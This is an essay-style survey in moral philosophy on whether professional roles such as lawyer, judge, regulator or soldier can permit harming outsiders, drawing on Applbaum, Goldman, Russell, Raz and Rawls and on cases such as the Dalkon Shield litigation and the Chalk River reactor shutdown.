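# Whether professional roles can create moral permissions to harm outsiders

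## What it means for a role to permit harm

Role morality is the part of ethics that deals with the duties and permissions attached to a position, such as lawyer, soldier, civil servant or company director. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as a doctor's duty to give her patients care that a passer-by does not owe them. But people in many occupations also claim that their position permits them to deceive, threaten, impoverish or kill in ways that would be wrong for anyone else. Some of the people they harm have nothing to do with the occupation and never agreed to its rules. Philosophers disagree about whether a position can give such a permission and, if it can, what the permission is based on.

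The philosopher Applbaum sets out the problem in *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000) with two imaginary countries. In one, Badland, all citizens pursue their own advantage and avoid harming others only when some penalty makes it prudent. Avarice talks Bully into buying a worthless painting, Bully dumps toxic waste near Cutthroat's backyard, and Cutthroat refuses to repay a loan from Avarice. With strict enough laws Badland might be a just society, since Kant thought just laws were possible even for a nation of devils, but nobody would call its people good.

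Across the border, in Roland, people have the same motives, but nobody acts for themselves. Each citizen entrusts their affairs to a trustee, who pledges to advance them, and each citizen is also someone else's trustee. Comity sells Arista's worthless painting to Bono and believes she owes it to Arista to get the best price. Arista lobbies for a law that will let Bono dispose of his poisons quickly, at some risk to Comity's health. Bono works the legal system to free Comity from her debt to Arista. The manipulations and harms are the same as in Badland, but the people of Roland spend their days meeting distasteful obligations and take pride in their virtue.

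Applbaum calls the puzzle the problem of hired hands: how can a professional have a duty to do for a client what it would be wrong to do for himself? The professional's promise to the client cannot be enough to create that duty, because a promise to wrong a third person, such as a contract killer's promise to kill, has no moral force. Acting with Arista's authority does not justify Comity's conduct either, since Arista had no permission to swindle Bono and so had none to pass on. If anything makes the sale a duty rather than a swindle, it must come from outside the agreement between Comity and Arista.

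### Roles, participants and outsiders

A role is a position in an institution or practice whose rules specify what its holder should do. Moreau (2023), in *Morality and Institutional Role Obligations*, uses "institution" broadly, for any set of practices or customs that puts people in publicly recognised positions and so lets them stand in certain relationships. This includes the family and the customs of hospitality as well as the law. A participant is someone who takes part in a practice and is bound by its rules. An outsider is someone the practice harms or endangers who has neither joined it nor agreed to its rules.

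The rules of a role are facts about an institution, and nothing guarantees that they are morally sound. Some are morally trivial, such as the soldier's duty to wear a uniform, which Moreau mentions. Others are morally bad. Applbaum's main historical example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Louis XVI appointed him, and he stayed in post through the Revolution, serving each faction that came to power and executing members of the one it had replaced. Sanson did his job well by its own standards, but that doesn't settle whether he ought to have done it, because there can be roles that a person performs well only by acting badly.

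### Four things that "my role allows it" can mean

Someone who defends an act by pointing to a role may be making any of four claims. The first is that the act is legal. The second is that the rules of the job allow or require it. The third is that the act is morally permitted, meaning it is not wrong. The fourth is that the act was wrong but the agent has an excuse, which is a reason to blame them less or not at all.

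Luban and Wendel (2017), in *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, discuss a case that gets a different answer on nearly every count. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused infections that left thousands of women sterile. When women sued, the manufacturer's lawyers drew up a set of humiliating pre-trial questions about their sexual habits and hygiene, which became known as the "Dirty Questions List". The official purpose was to find some other cause of the infections. The real purpose, in Luban and Wendel's account, was to frighten the women into dropping their cases, and many did.

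The questions were legal, because the judge let the lawyers ask them. The rules of the job also allowed them, at least on the common view that a lawyer should pursue the client's interests zealously up to the limit of the law. Luban and Wendel still think the tactic was wrong, because it defended the client by humiliating innocent people. Whether anyone had an excuse depends on the individual. Luban and Wendel see no excuse for the lawyers who chose the strategy. A new associate who read out the questions because a senior colleague had assured her that the doctors needed the answers would have a fairly good excuse, but the questioning would still be wrong.

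Other cases also show that one of the four claims can be true without another. Diplomatic immunity protects the holder of a role from prosecution but, as Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses*, does not clear him of blame as justifications and excuses do. A diplomat who hits a pedestrian and invokes immunity has not shown that his driving was acceptable or that he should be treated leniently. Applbaum considers two claims that a campaign strategist might make. The first is that the rules of her role require her to smear an opponent by any legal means, and the second is that morality requires her to obey those rules. The first could well be true, but it does not imply the second.

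Permission and excuse are the easiest of the four to confuse, because both can leave no one to blame. But if an act is permitted, the next person in the job may do it too, and bystanders generally should not stop it. An excuse covers only the person who has it, so others should still avoid the act and institutions should still try to prevent it.

### Harm, wrong and risk

To harm someone is to leave them worse off, while to wrong someone is to treat them in a way that they have a claim against. A baker who opens across the road from a rival and makes better bread may ruin him without wronging him, since nobody has a claim to keep their customers. A trustee who reads a client's private letters and tells no one wrongs the client, even if the client ends up no worse off. A role has to supply a special permission only where the act would otherwise be wrong, so the baker does not need one.

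A professional who has harmed someone can therefore answer the complaint in two ways. She can say that the person never had a claim against such treatment, or that the person had one but something weightier overrode it. She may owe the person more if the second answer is the right one. Moreau observes that an overridden obligation can leave a residue, meaning things that the person should still do or feel towards those to whom she owed it. The same is plausible for a claim not to be harmed. If the professional was right to override it, she may still owe compensation, or at least regret.

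Roland also contains both certain harm and risk. Bono's loss on the painting is certain once he has paid, while Arista's lobbying only raises the chance that Comity will fall ill, which may never happen. It would be odd if every risk that came to nothing wronged the person exposed to it, since then nobody could permissibly drive a car. But if we counted risks as harmless until someone fell ill, we would permit a great deal. Suppose the new disposal law gives each of a million people a one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal illness. The lobbyist can honestly tell each resident that she is very unlikely to come to harm. Yet the expected number of deaths is ten (1,000,000 × 1/100,000), and if the illnesses strike independently, the chance that nobody dies is about one in 22,000, so the lobbyist could not honestly tell the residents as a group that nobody will die.

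Officials and executives are more likely to approve a hazard than to hit someone, so much of the harm that people do in roles comes from imposing risks. Whether imposing a risk is acceptable seems to depend on how large it is, who gains from it, and whether the people exposed had any say or impose similar risks in return. Drivers, for example, endanger one another and all benefit from driving, while a village downwind of a factory that employs none of its residents is exposed to the smoke without benefiting from the factory.

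### Why outsiders are the hard case

Roland has no outsiders. Its trusteeships form a closed circle in which Comity acts for Arista, Arista for Bono, and Bono for Comity, and each trustee harms the person who is looking after their own affairs. Comity palms off a worthless painting on Bono while Bono is getting her out of debt. Everyone both loses and gains from the system. If Bono complains about the painting, the others can point out that he too has a trustee, who is bending the law for him at that moment. This answer may not be good enough, but it is addressed to Bono and appeals to things he has accepted.

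Now suppose that Bono's poisons get into the well of a farmer across the border. The farmer has no trustee in Roland, doesn't benefit from its arrangements and had no vote on the disposal law. Most of the reasons the people of Roland can give one another for their customs don't justify those customs to the farmer.

Actual practices harm outsiders in the same way. According to an answer on the website AskPhilosophers, the lawyer's role raises more interesting moral questions when her conduct hurts innocent third parties, because the opposing side ideally has its own lawyer. The women in the Dalkon Shield litigation were reluctant participants who had gone to court only because the company's product had injured them. The list also included a demand for the names and addresses of their sexual partners, who had not sued anyone, presumably so that the company's lawyers could ask them the same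 intimate questions.

Outsiders also show the difference between two questions that Applbaum separates. The first is why a professional may attend to the client's interests and leave other moral considerations to other people. The usual answer is a division of moral labour, in which each person pursues a narrow aim and the system as a whole takes everything into account. The second is why the professional may harm the people affected by their actions, particularly by deceit, coercion or violence. Answering the first question does not settle the second. And the division of labour seems least convincing from the position of someone like the farmer, whose interests nobody in the system is assigned to defend.

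### Two strategies of defence

Some defenders hold that a role changes what the act is. On this view, a lawyer who persuades a jury of something she knows to be false is advocating rather than lying, so the rule against lying does not apply. On a variant of this view, the act stays the same, but the office performs it rather than the person who holds the office. Applbaum calls this the "no-hands" solution to the problem of hired hands. If either version succeeds, the professional has done nothing that needs permission.

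Other defenders admit that the act is deceit, coercion or killing, but claim that the role permits it. They then have to explain where the permission comes from. Possible sources include the consent of the person harmed, fairness among people who play by the same rules, something the victim did to lose the claim not to be harmed, the authority of a legitimate government, and the good that the whole practice does. Several of these depend on a tie between the victim and the practice, which outsiders often lack.

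The second strategy is more demanding under some moral theories than others. As a contractualist, Applbaum looks for a reason that each person who bears the burden would accept if she were reasonable. He grants that a straightforward utilitarian, who adds up benefits and burdens across everybody, would have no deep objection to an adversarial profession whose benefits at least equal its burdens. He concludes that roles ordinarily cannot create permissions to do what would otherwise be wrong.

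### The question from Montaigne to the 1970s

The French essayist Montaigne, in *Essays of Michel de Montaigne*, wrote in 1588 that every government has "necessary offices" that are both abject and vicious, because the public good requires somebody to betray, lie and massacre. He compared these offices to the poisons that people take to preserve their health. He thought public need might excuse such acts, but not that the office made them right. Those who take the offices "sacrifice their honour and conscience" for their country, as others once gave their lives. Montaigne, who had carried messages between warring princes, said he would rather go to the galleys than lie and betray on commission. He also told of Witold, a prince of Lithuania, who made condemned men carry out their own sentences because he thought it strange to make a third person, innocent of the crime, guilty of a homicide.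 Montaigne went further for rulers in real extremity. He thought a prince forced by necessity to break his word commits no vice, though one who did so without regret would have a conscience in poor condition.

The most famous statement of the problem comes from Macaulay's essay *Francis Bacon*, which the Edinburgh Review published in 1837 as *Lord Bacon*. Macaulay, a historian who had trained as a lawyer, asked whether a man should put on a wig and do for a guinea what he would otherwise think it "wicked and infamous to do for an empire". He expressly declined to answer the question. His subject was Bacon's conduct in prosecuting the Earl of Essex, who had been Bacon's friend and benefactor, on a capital charge. Macaulay allowed that if Bacon had done no more than professional rules required, he was "blameless, or, at least, excusable", a phrase that shifts from permission to excuse. But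 he argued that no such rules covered Bacon, because advocates had always had to use discretion when the prisoner had no right to counsel, and that Bacon went far beyond what a conviction needed.

In the same passage Macaulay recalled the lawyers who had helped bring about the death of Sir Thomas Armstrong under the last Stuart kings. Their defenders later pleaded that they had "only acted professionally", and the House of Commons shouted the plea down. The elder Hampden said that if the profession of the law gave a man authority to murder at this rate, it was in everyone's interest to rise up and exterminate the profession. People outside a practice are entitled to object as he did, since they have no obvious reason to honour a permission its members have granted themselves.

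Luban and Wendel report that very few jurists or philosophers wrote about the ethics of lawyers in the century before the 1970s. They connect the revival of interest with the civil rights movement and the opposition to the Vietnam War, which had made institutions suspect. Richard Wasserstrom, a philosopher and civil rights lawyer, began the revival in 1975 with an article in which he worried that the lawyer's role makes its holder "at best systematically amoral" towards everyone except the client. Charles Fried defended the lawyer in 1976, asking whether a good lawyer can be a good person. The question still draws replies. Wu (2025) argues in *Ross, Moral Intuitionism, and the Role-Differentiated Amorality of Lawyers* that the role does not detach lawyers from common morality. Wasserstrom had left the matter open for most legal work, but according to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on *Lawyers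 as Professionals*, he put the burden of proof on whoever claims that it is desirable for people in a role to set ordinary moral considerations aside.

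## Strong and weak role differentiation

Wasserstrom called the conduct that troubled him role-differentiated behaviour. As quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, he held that a role often makes it "appropriate and desirable" for its holder to put aside considerations, especially moral ones, that would otherwise be "relevant if not decisive". His main example was the lawyer, but he thought the pattern was common and also illustrated it with a parent and a scientist, whom few of us suspect of wrongdoing.

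Someone who had to divide money among children she didn't know would presumably ask which of them needed it most. Wasserstrom observed, in a passage Wu quotes, that the relevant considerations are very different once her own child is among them. She may put her own child first, and perhaps she must, even if the others are needier. Wasserstrom held that the scientist's role is to expand human knowledge, so a physicist working on atomic theory may disregard what other people will do with her results.

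A parent has a special relationship with a particular child, as a doctor has with a patient, but the scientist has no particular person to look after. If she has a permission, it rests on a division of labour in which other people decide how to use the knowledge, so its strength depends on how responsibly they decide. A physicist who knows that her results will go straight to a government that means to bomb a city can't say that others will take care of the consequences.

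Wasserstrom's definition leaves two things open. Lee's *Roles and Moral Irrelevance* quotes him on the lawyer's "required indifference" to ends and consequences, where "required" could mean required by the rules of the job or by morality. The definition also doesn't specify how much difference a role is supposed to make. Setting aside a consideration that would have counted a little is much easier to defend than setting aside one that would have settled the matter.

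### Goldman's test

Alan Goldman's *The Moral Foundations of Professional Ethics* (1980) examines how much a role changes what its holders morally may or must do. By his definition, quoted in Russell's *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (2025), a role is strongly differentiated if its holders may or must "ignore or weigh less heavily what would otherwise be morally overriding considerations". A role is weakly differentiated if it adds duties and facts to be weighed but leaves ordinary moral reasons at their full weight.

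A lifeguard's role is weakly differentiated. She has a duty to swim out to a drowning stranger that bathers may not have, and her training makes the swim safer for her than for them. But if she could only get there in time by driving the beach buggy over a child, the harm to the child would count against doing so as much as it would for any other driver.

Almost everyone accepts weak differentiation, so the dispute is about the strong kind. The difficulty, as von Eschenbach (2023) puts it, is explaining how ordinary morality can justify its own violation if it is the basis of professional morality.

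Goldman's solution is to apply ordinary morality to the policy as well as to the single act. On his test, strong differentiation is justified if the institution serves a vital moral purpose and would fail in that purpose if professionals were free to decide each case on all the relevant moral considerations. It isn't enough that the institution is valuable, or that the norms of the role usually give the right answer, because a professional can treat such norms as rules of thumb and drop them when they give the wrong one.

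Goldman thought that judges pass this test. Suppose a valid statute lets a landlord evict a tenant who is a month behind on the rent, and a judge thinks it would be cruel to evict a particular tenant who is sick. She may well be right about this tenant. But if judges in general set aside valid laws whenever they disliked the result, nobody could rely on the law, and judges would be overruling the legislature according to opinions that differed from one court to the next. The harm comes from many such decisions together, though each may look justified by itself. So a judge should normally apply the law even when it conflicts with her own moral view of the case.

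Goldman found no justification for strong role differentiation in the other professions he examined. Politicians have heavy responsibilities, but he denied that public office entitles them to override people's moral rights for the general good. He thought lawyers should help clients get only what the clients have a moral right to, whereas a strongly differentiated role would require lawyers to seek anything the client wanted within the law. He rejected doctors' claim to a special authority to deceive or overrule patients for the sake of their health, because people have a right to run their own lives and may value other things more than health. He also rejected the claim that business managers must put profit first, since nothing in the purpose of a market requires them to disregard the rights of the people a business harms.

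The judge's case is also unusual because the tenant is a participant in the legal system, a fact Goldman's test does not mention. She lives under the same law as everyone else, gets a hearing before she loses her home and, in a democracy, has a vote on whether the statute should stand. It's much less clear that the same reasoning would satisfy an outsider. The test is whether an institution would fail in its purpose without strict adherence to the role, and an institution could have a vital purpose for its members while harming outsiders.

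The test is also hard to apply outside the courtroom. It requires us to compare a whole system in which professionals follow the special norm with one in which they use their own judgment. The comparison seems easy for judges, but philosophers have been arguing since the 1970s about the comparison for lawyers.

### Whether parenthood is a strong role

Parenthood seems to count against a general suspicion of strongly differentiated roles. If every decent parent may disregard needier children in favour of their own, strong differentiation is part of everyday life, and the professions need no special defence.

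Judith Andre objected to this framing in *Role Morality as a Complex Instance of Ordinary Morality* (1991). She argues that ordinary morality already includes duties that arise from particular relationships, so it is a mistake to treat it as a set of impartial rules from which parents are exempt. A parent's duties are what ordinary morality requires of someone who has a child. Wu argues similarly that lawyers stay within common morality, drawing on W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, which includes both keeping promises and preventing pain. None of these duties always takes priority over the others.

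Other philosophers doubt that we can explain these duties without appealing to roles. *Morality and Role Obligations* (2023) says that many of our most important duties are bound up with the institutional roles we occupy, and are apparently owed to people as more than just persons. Fenton (2017), in *Who counts as a parent for the purposes of filial obligations*, argues that parenthood is a role, so whoever fills it is a parent, with or without a biological tie. If Fenton is right, the facts of birth can't generate the duties, but Andre's view doesn't require them to. A stepfather who has brought up a girl for ten years has let her come to depend on him, which is an ordinary reason for him to look after her.

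For outsiders it matters less which side is right, because being a parent gives someone much more freedom not to help other people's children but hardly any more freedom to harm them. A mother may pay for her daughter's piano lessons when the same money would buy mosquito nets for children in danger of malaria, but she may not steal the nets and sell them to pay for the lessons. We might forgive a father who pushed a stranger's child out of a lifeboat to make room for his own, but we would be excusing what he did, not saying it was permissible.

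The parent's role is weakly differentiated with respect to harm, whether or not it is strongly differentiated with respect to help. Lawyers and soldiers who cite parents as a precedent are claiming a permission to harm, which the parent's role doesn't provide.

### Balancing, shielding and filtering

Russell distinguishes three models of how a role affects its holder's reasons, meaning the considerations that count for or against doing something.

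On the balancing model, a role only adds reasons. The holder weighs the reasons that come with the job alongside the reasons she would have had anyway, and does whatever the weightier reasons support. The job's reasons get their weight from the good the institution does and from how much of that good is at stake in the particular case. If breaking a rule of the role would do more good than harm, counting the damage to the institution, she should break it. Russell takes David Luban's theory of legal ethics as the most explicit statement of this model.

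Critics object that this makes roles pointless. If a lawyer should follow the rules of her role only when following them is best anyway, she may as well forget that she is a lawyer and ask what a good person would do. Wasserman (1990), in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing*, sharpens the objection by arguing that the good a large institution does rarely depends on any single act. One lawyer who quietly betrays one client's secret will not destroy the trust that clients place in lawyers, so the value of that trust gives her almost no reason to keep this secret. Wasserman cites Ross's similar observation that people who defend promise-keeping by its usefulness tend to overestimate the damage one broken promise does.

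The objection shows that an institution's value adds little weight to a role-holder's reasons for acting, but this doesn't obviously count against the model. Roles would still matter because they establish who is responsible for what, lead others to rely on that, and often come with a promise. Wasserman himself thought Luban had allowed lawyers too much. Russell calls balancing the proper default and complains that it undercuts the significance many professionals take their roles to have. But professionals' own sense of that significance is poor evidence when the question is whether they may harm people who don't share it.

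On the shielding model, a legitimate role comes with its own moral code. The holder first asks whether the role is legitimate. Legitimacy is all-or-nothing, and an institution can have it while being unfair or badly designed in many ways. If the role is legitimate, its rules settle what she should do, and outside reasons are excluded rather than outweighed. If the role is illegitimate, she has to weigh everything, as on the balancing model.

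Tim Dare defends a view of this kind, which he calls the indirect approach, in *The Counsel of Rogues?* (2009). On this view, people should use ordinary morality to decide whether there should be a practice of legal representation and what its rules should be. Once the rules are set, lawyers should act on them rather than on the reasons behind them. Dare argues that people who disagree about how to live need institutions to settle what each of them is entitled to, and that a lawyer who reopens the moral question whenever she dislikes the answer replaces that settlement with her own view. She can campaign to change a rule, but she should follow it in the meantime. Dare also keeps the role fairly narrow, since his lawyer must zealously pursue only the client's legal rights, not everything the client wants.

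Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant, gave an example that makes shielding attractive. If a cabinet minister, an opposition politician, a civil servant and a journalist are asked whether the prime minister is doing a good job, the minister has to say yes, the opposition politician has to say no, and the civil servant has to decline to answer. Only the journalist can say what he thinks, but that doesn't make him the most moral of the four. Yet Quinlan also said that no role overrides certain basic requirements, including honesty and "avoiding gratuitous hurt to other people". Russell points out that a shielding theorist can't easily explain these exceptions. If the rules of a legitimate role block outside reasons, they should block these requirements too, and the role's own rules may not forbid hurting people.

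The example is also an easy case because nobody gets hurt. The minister's loyal answer deceives hardly anyone, since everybody knows that ministers have to give such answers.

### Raz's soldier

Russell's own proposal is the filtering model, in which a role excludes some outside reasons and leaves the rest in place. It relies on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's distinction between two levels of reasons. Most reasons count directly for or against an act, while second-level reasons concern whether to act on other reasons. An exclusionary reason is a second-level reason not to act on certain other reasons, however strong they are.

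In Raz's example, a commanding officer orders a soldier called Jeremy to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend urges Jeremy to disobey and gives weighty reasons. Jeremy admits that the friend may be right about them, but he thinks it makes no difference, because it isn't for a subordinate to decide what is best. He claims that the order removes the tradesman's interest in the van from the reasons he may act on, rather than outweighing it.

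An order excludes only some of the reasons against obeying it. Raz thought Jeremy should refuse if the officer ordered him to torture the tradesman, because the order would not exclude the reasons against torture, and those reasons would outweigh it.

Luban objected that someone with an exclusionary reason "need not think about moral issues at all". Russell answers that Jeremy must use moral judgment to work out where the exclusion stops. That seems right, but his answer then depends on how Jeremy works this out.

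Russell adds a distinction between being required to set reasons aside and being allowed to. A judge must set aside her sympathy for the tenant. A tobacco lobbyist, in Russell's example, may set aside the health of smokers, but his job doesn't forbid him to consider it. If someone complains to the judge, she can answer that she wasn't free to consider the point. The lobbyist can't give that answer, because he was free to consider smokers' health and chose not to. Russell compares him to a person who uses the right to free speech to say obnoxious things, and who is still obnoxious even though he acts within his rights.

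For the person harmed, an optional exclusion seems the harder kind to accept. The role-holder could have spared her without failing in any duty.

### Chalk River

Russell's main evidence for filtering is a dispute about a nuclear reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. A state-owned company, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), ran the National Research Universal reactor, which entered service in 1957 and produced isotopes that hospitals use in scans and cancer treatment. According to the Canadian Nuclear Society (2022), the reactor met 70 per cent of world demand, and about 160,000 patients a month needed such isotopes. Hospitals can't stockpile the most important one, molybdenum-99, because half of it decays every 66 hours.

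In November 2007 AECL shut the reactor down for routine maintenance. The reactor's licence required two cooling pumps to be connected to an earthquake-proof emergency power supply, and that month inspectors from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission found that they were not. AECL kept the reactor shut while it connected them, and isotopes ran short. CTV News' *Fired nuclear watchdog boss wants judicial review* reported that the commission's president, Linda Keen, had ordered the shutdown. But Keen told a parliamentary committee that AECL had extended it, though she had said at the time that the commission would otherwise have ordered it.

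On 8 December the minister of natural resources, Gary Lunn, telephoned Keen and asked her to convene a hearing at once to approve a restart, according to the Federal Court's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009). She replied that AECL had not yet applied and that she could hold a quick hearing when it did. She later told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources (*Evidence*, 2008) that, with neither pump connected to the emergency supply, the chance of a fuel failure was one in a thousand, against an international standard of one in a million. She also said that the law gave the commission no authority to consider the supply of isotopes for patients.

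AECL (2008) disputed her figures the same day. It denied that an international standard of one in a million existed for fuel failures, and it said that one in a thousand was the assumed yearly chance of a severe earthquake at the site. For fuel to fail, the power grid, the diesel generators and the batteries would also all have to fail, and the staff would have to do nothing for about an hour. AECL was not a neutral source, but the Canadian Nuclear Society also describes the figure as the frequency of a damaging earthquake. If they are right, the chance of such an earthquake over four months was about one in 3,000, and a fuel failure was even less likely. So Russell's description of Keen's figure as the risk of a "major reactor failure" probably overstates the danger.

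Parliament settled the matter within two days. Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-38* (2007), which became law on 12 December, let AECL run the reactor for 120 days despite the licence conditions about the pumps, as long as AECL was satisfied that it was safe. The commission objected that this made AECL its own regulator, according to the debate reproduced by openparliament.ca (2007). The House of Commons passed the bill unanimously. AECL connected one of the two pumps on 14 December and restarted the reactor on the 16th. In January the government removed Keen as president for a lack of leadership.

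Russell thinks that Parliament was right to restart the reactor and that Keen was right not to approve it. One committee member took much the same view, telling Keen that her party had voted for the bill as the lesser of two evils and had never doubted Keen's judgment. Russell argues that these two judgments make no sense together on the balancing model. On that model, if restarting was best, all things considered, Keen should have approved it and was officious to insist on her mandate.

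A defender of balancing can reply that Keen and Parliament had different options, so weighing the reasons could favor different decisions for each. If Keen had approved the restart because of the isotopes, she would have exceeded her legal powers as she understood them and yielded to a minister who was pressuring an independent regulator. She would also have been judging something she knew little about, since the commission did not monitor isotope supplies. And she could expect Parliament to act within days if it disagreed. These are all ordinary reasons, and together they may well have outweighed a short extra delay.

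Russell expects this kind of reply and says it misses the deeper problem, that balancing misdescribes how Keen should have thought. But a theory about what makes an act right need not be a procedure for deciding. A balancing theorist can recommend that regulators stop weighing the need for isotopes against the risk of earthquakes, for the same reason that a driver shouldn't work out at each red light whether stopping is worthwhile. Chalk River shows that officials should sometimes reason as if some considerations were filtered out, but not that those considerations have lost their force.

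The case also shows how hard it can be to tell what a filter excludes. The commission's statute required it to prevent "unreasonable risk" to health and safety from the production and use of nuclear substances. Bradley Trost, a government member of the committee, pointed out that the act did not rule out concern for cancer patients and gave the commission emergency powers. The government had issued a directive on 10 December instructing the commission to consider patients who depend on isotopes. Keen took this as an admission that the commission's job had not previously included considering them. Both readings of the statute are possible, and on the filtering model they lead to opposite verdicts on Keen.

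### How far Chalk River supports a licence to endanger

Even if Keen was right that her role excluded the shortage, this would not show that roles can permit people to endanger others, because the exclusion removed a reason for imposing a danger, not a reason against doing so. Suppose the shortage counted 10 in favour of restarting the reactor and the danger counted 4 against. On the full balance, the reactor should be restarted. Excluding the shortage leaves only the danger, so Keen should refuse. Now suppose a factory manager is considering a hazardous process, where the gain to the firm counts 4 in favour and the danger to the neighbours counts 10 against. Excluding the danger leaves only the gain, so the manager should use the process.

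Keen's role took away reasons for exposing people to danger, so she had fewer permissions than she would have had without it. The factory manager's role would have to take away reasons against exposing them. People who lived near the reactor had no complaint against this limit on Keen's reasons, but the manager's neighbours would have a great deal to complain about.

One objection is that this contrast is too neat. The patients who needed scans were also outsiders to nuclear regulation, and Keen understood her role as requiring her not to act on their interests. Some of them may have been in serious danger. So in the Chalk River case, a role does seem to have excluded grave harm to outsiders from consideration.

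But Keen did nothing to the patients that they had a claim against. She declined to approve a reactor that did not meet its licence. Parliament was also in a position to act on the reasons she set aside, because it could consider both the patients and the risk of an earthquake. The minister was not really in that position, and told the committee that "our total focus was on resuming the production of isotopes", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #9 for Natural Resources*. Russell agrees that this matters, and says we might judge Keen differently if lawmakers had been unable to react quickly. Someone who sees no moral difference between harming people and failing to help them will give more weight to the patients and to how fast Parliament could act. Even so, the case supports letting a role exclude outsiders' interests only while somebody else is there to protect them.

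### The three models and grave harm to outsiders

In a hypothetical case, a legitimate authority runs a dam that protects a city. Its rules require the engineer on duty to open the gates when the water reaches a certain mark. One night the water reaches the mark, and the engineer can see a dozen foreign campers asleep in the channel below. They will drown if he opens the gates now, but if he waits until someone has woken them, basements in the city will flood.

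On the balancing model he should wait, because twelve lives outweigh the basements and one night's breach of the rule. Being the engineer makes little difference, and the campers count for as much as anyone else. But if the alternative were thousands of deaths in the city, a balancing theorist who simply adds up lives would have him open the gates despite the danger to the campers. Wasserman describes a case of Luban's in which a famine-relief officer keeps quiet about a planned murder, because a local boss will withhold his trucks if she warns the victim. Luban thought the lives the food would save could outweigh what she owed the victim. Even there, the role does not create the permission, because anyone who could feed a starving village by keeping silent would have the same reasons.

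On the shielding model, the engineer should open the gates. The authority is legitimate and the rule is clear, so the campers' presence is only a reason to change the rule later. Hardly anyone would accept this. Dare could answer that a legitimate authority would have a rule about people in the channel, or that the best interpretation of the existing rule already covers them. Either answer would save the campers, but each creates a problem for the model. On the first, the authority loses its legitimacy over one missing clause, although legitimacy was supposed to survive defective rules. On the second, the engineer reads into the rules whatever ordinary morality requires, so the shield has no effect.

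On the filtering model, the answer depends on whether the engineer's role excludes the campers' lives from consideration, which the model does not specify. Russell admits he can say little about how to defend a particular filter. He expects defences to appeal to the kind of institution involved, such as a hierarchy or a competition, and he hesitates to rule out legitimate roles that exclude even considerations of honesty and of not harming people.

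This is a serious gap when the harm is grave. Raz's soldier may take the van but may not torture its owner, and the natural explanation is that torture is much worse. As Russell notes, a balancing theorist would say the same thing, because she thinks the reasons against torture are too strong for an order to outweigh. If we have to judge how badly an act would hurt someone before we know whether the role excludes that harm from consideration, we have already weighed the harm, and filtering starts to look like balancing.

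A filtering theorist needs some other way to draw the line. *Moral Judgment and Professional Legitimation* suggests one for lawyers. On this account, the function of law is to settle moral disagreement by a procedure, and the settlement, though provisional, rules out acting on ordinary moral reasons. Presumably a lawyer should then set aside the considerations that the settlement has dealt with. This has the advantage of not depending on how grave the harm is. But a settlement deals with disagreements among the people who are party to it, and the campers are not party to the law of the dam. A role would therefore exclude far fewer moral considerations when outsiders are affected. The same would follow from Chalk River if Keen was entitled to set the patients aside because Parliament could look after them.

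The tradesman with the van raises a further difficulty, because he too is an outsider who isn't in the army and has promised it nothing. Even if Raz is right that the order gives Jeremy a reason not to act on the tradesman's interests, that reason comes from Jeremy's relationship with his officer. It explains why Jeremy should obey, but not why the tradesman should lose his van. Applbaum rejects filtering altogether, arguing that people in roles remain persons and face every reason that persons face. But even someone who accepts filtering has to explain what happened to the tradesman's claim. There may be a good answer if he lives under the country's law and it lets the army requisition vehicles and pay for them, but if he lives across the border, Jeremy's orders don't answer his claim.

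## Whether a role changes what the act is

Some defenders of professional roles would deny that Jeremy needs moral permission to take the tradesman's van, because they think a role can change what the act is. Applbaum calls this the argument of redescription. Its defenders reply "There is no otherwise" when asked how a role can permit what would otherwise be wrong.

The argument runs as follows:

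1. Some acts exist only within a practice, because the rules of the practice define them.
2. Only those rules can determine whether someone was right to perform such an act.
3. What the professional does, such as advocating for a client, is an act of this kind.
4. So the professional has done nothing that would otherwise be wrong, and needs no special permission.

### Rules that create acts

The idea that rules can define acts owes much to *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), by the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls used "practice" to mean an activity structured by rules that set up offices, moves, penalties and so on. His main example was baseball. People can throw a ball, run, or swing a piece of wood without playing a game, but whatever movements they make, they can't steal a base or strike out unless a game is going on.

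Rawls contrasted such rules with rules of thumb, which sum up past decisions. A doctor might have a rule of thumb against telling dying patients what is wrong with them. Without the rule, there would still be dying patients and doctors telling them so. The doctor can also always ask whether following it is right in a particular case. By contrast, a batter can't sensibly ask for a fourth strike on the ground that it would be best on this occasion. He can argue that baseball would be a better game with four strikes, but he would be arguing as a reformer rather than as a batter.

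Rawls separated the justification of a practice from the justification of an act that falls under it. If a boy asks why a certain man is in jail, his father will answer that the man robbed a bank and a court convicted him. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, his father will answer that it protects the public. The good that punishment does is a reason for a legislator to set up courts and prisons, but a judge should look only at whether this man broke the law.

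A defender of professional roles can extend the point to lawyers. On this view, a lawyer only has to show that the rules of trials allow it to justify cross-examining a truthful witness, and anyone who dislikes the result should complain to the people who make the rules.

Rules that make a new kind of act possible are usually called constitutive rules, a name supplied by the philosopher John Searle in *Speech Acts* (1969). They typically work by having one thing count as another, as certain pieces of paper count as money. Regulative rules govern something that people could do anyway, as table manners govern eating. *Are Lawyers Liars?* (Applbaum 1998) explains Searle's view that paper is money only because people treat it as money, but that once they do, no single person's opinion can change whether a given note is money. By the same reasoning, it is a fact that the lawyer is cross-examining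 the witness, and a critic can't make it false by calling it something else.

But Rawls's claims were much weaker than the redescription argument requires. He thought that "relatively few actions of the moral life are defined by practices", and he denied that his view implied anything about whether people should accept their society's practices.

Rawls also saw that defining a term doesn't remove a moral objection. Critics had accused utilitarians of being willing to punish the innocent for the good of society. A utilitarian could reply that punishment is by definition for an offence, so nobody can justify punishing the innocent. Rawls thought the question was whether utilitarians would have to accept making innocent people suffer, "whether or not one calls this punishment". He invented the word "telishment" for an institution that lets officials frame an innocent man when they think it will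 deter crime. He argued that such an institution would work badly, and did not claim that its rules and separate name would protect it from criticism.

### Why the earlier description stays true

Applbaum once suggested that lawyers might accurately be called serial liars, because they repeatedly try to get others to believe things they themselves think are false. Lawyers replied indignantly that he had misdescribed their work. In *Are Lawyers Liars?* he argues that it is the lawyers who misdescribe it.

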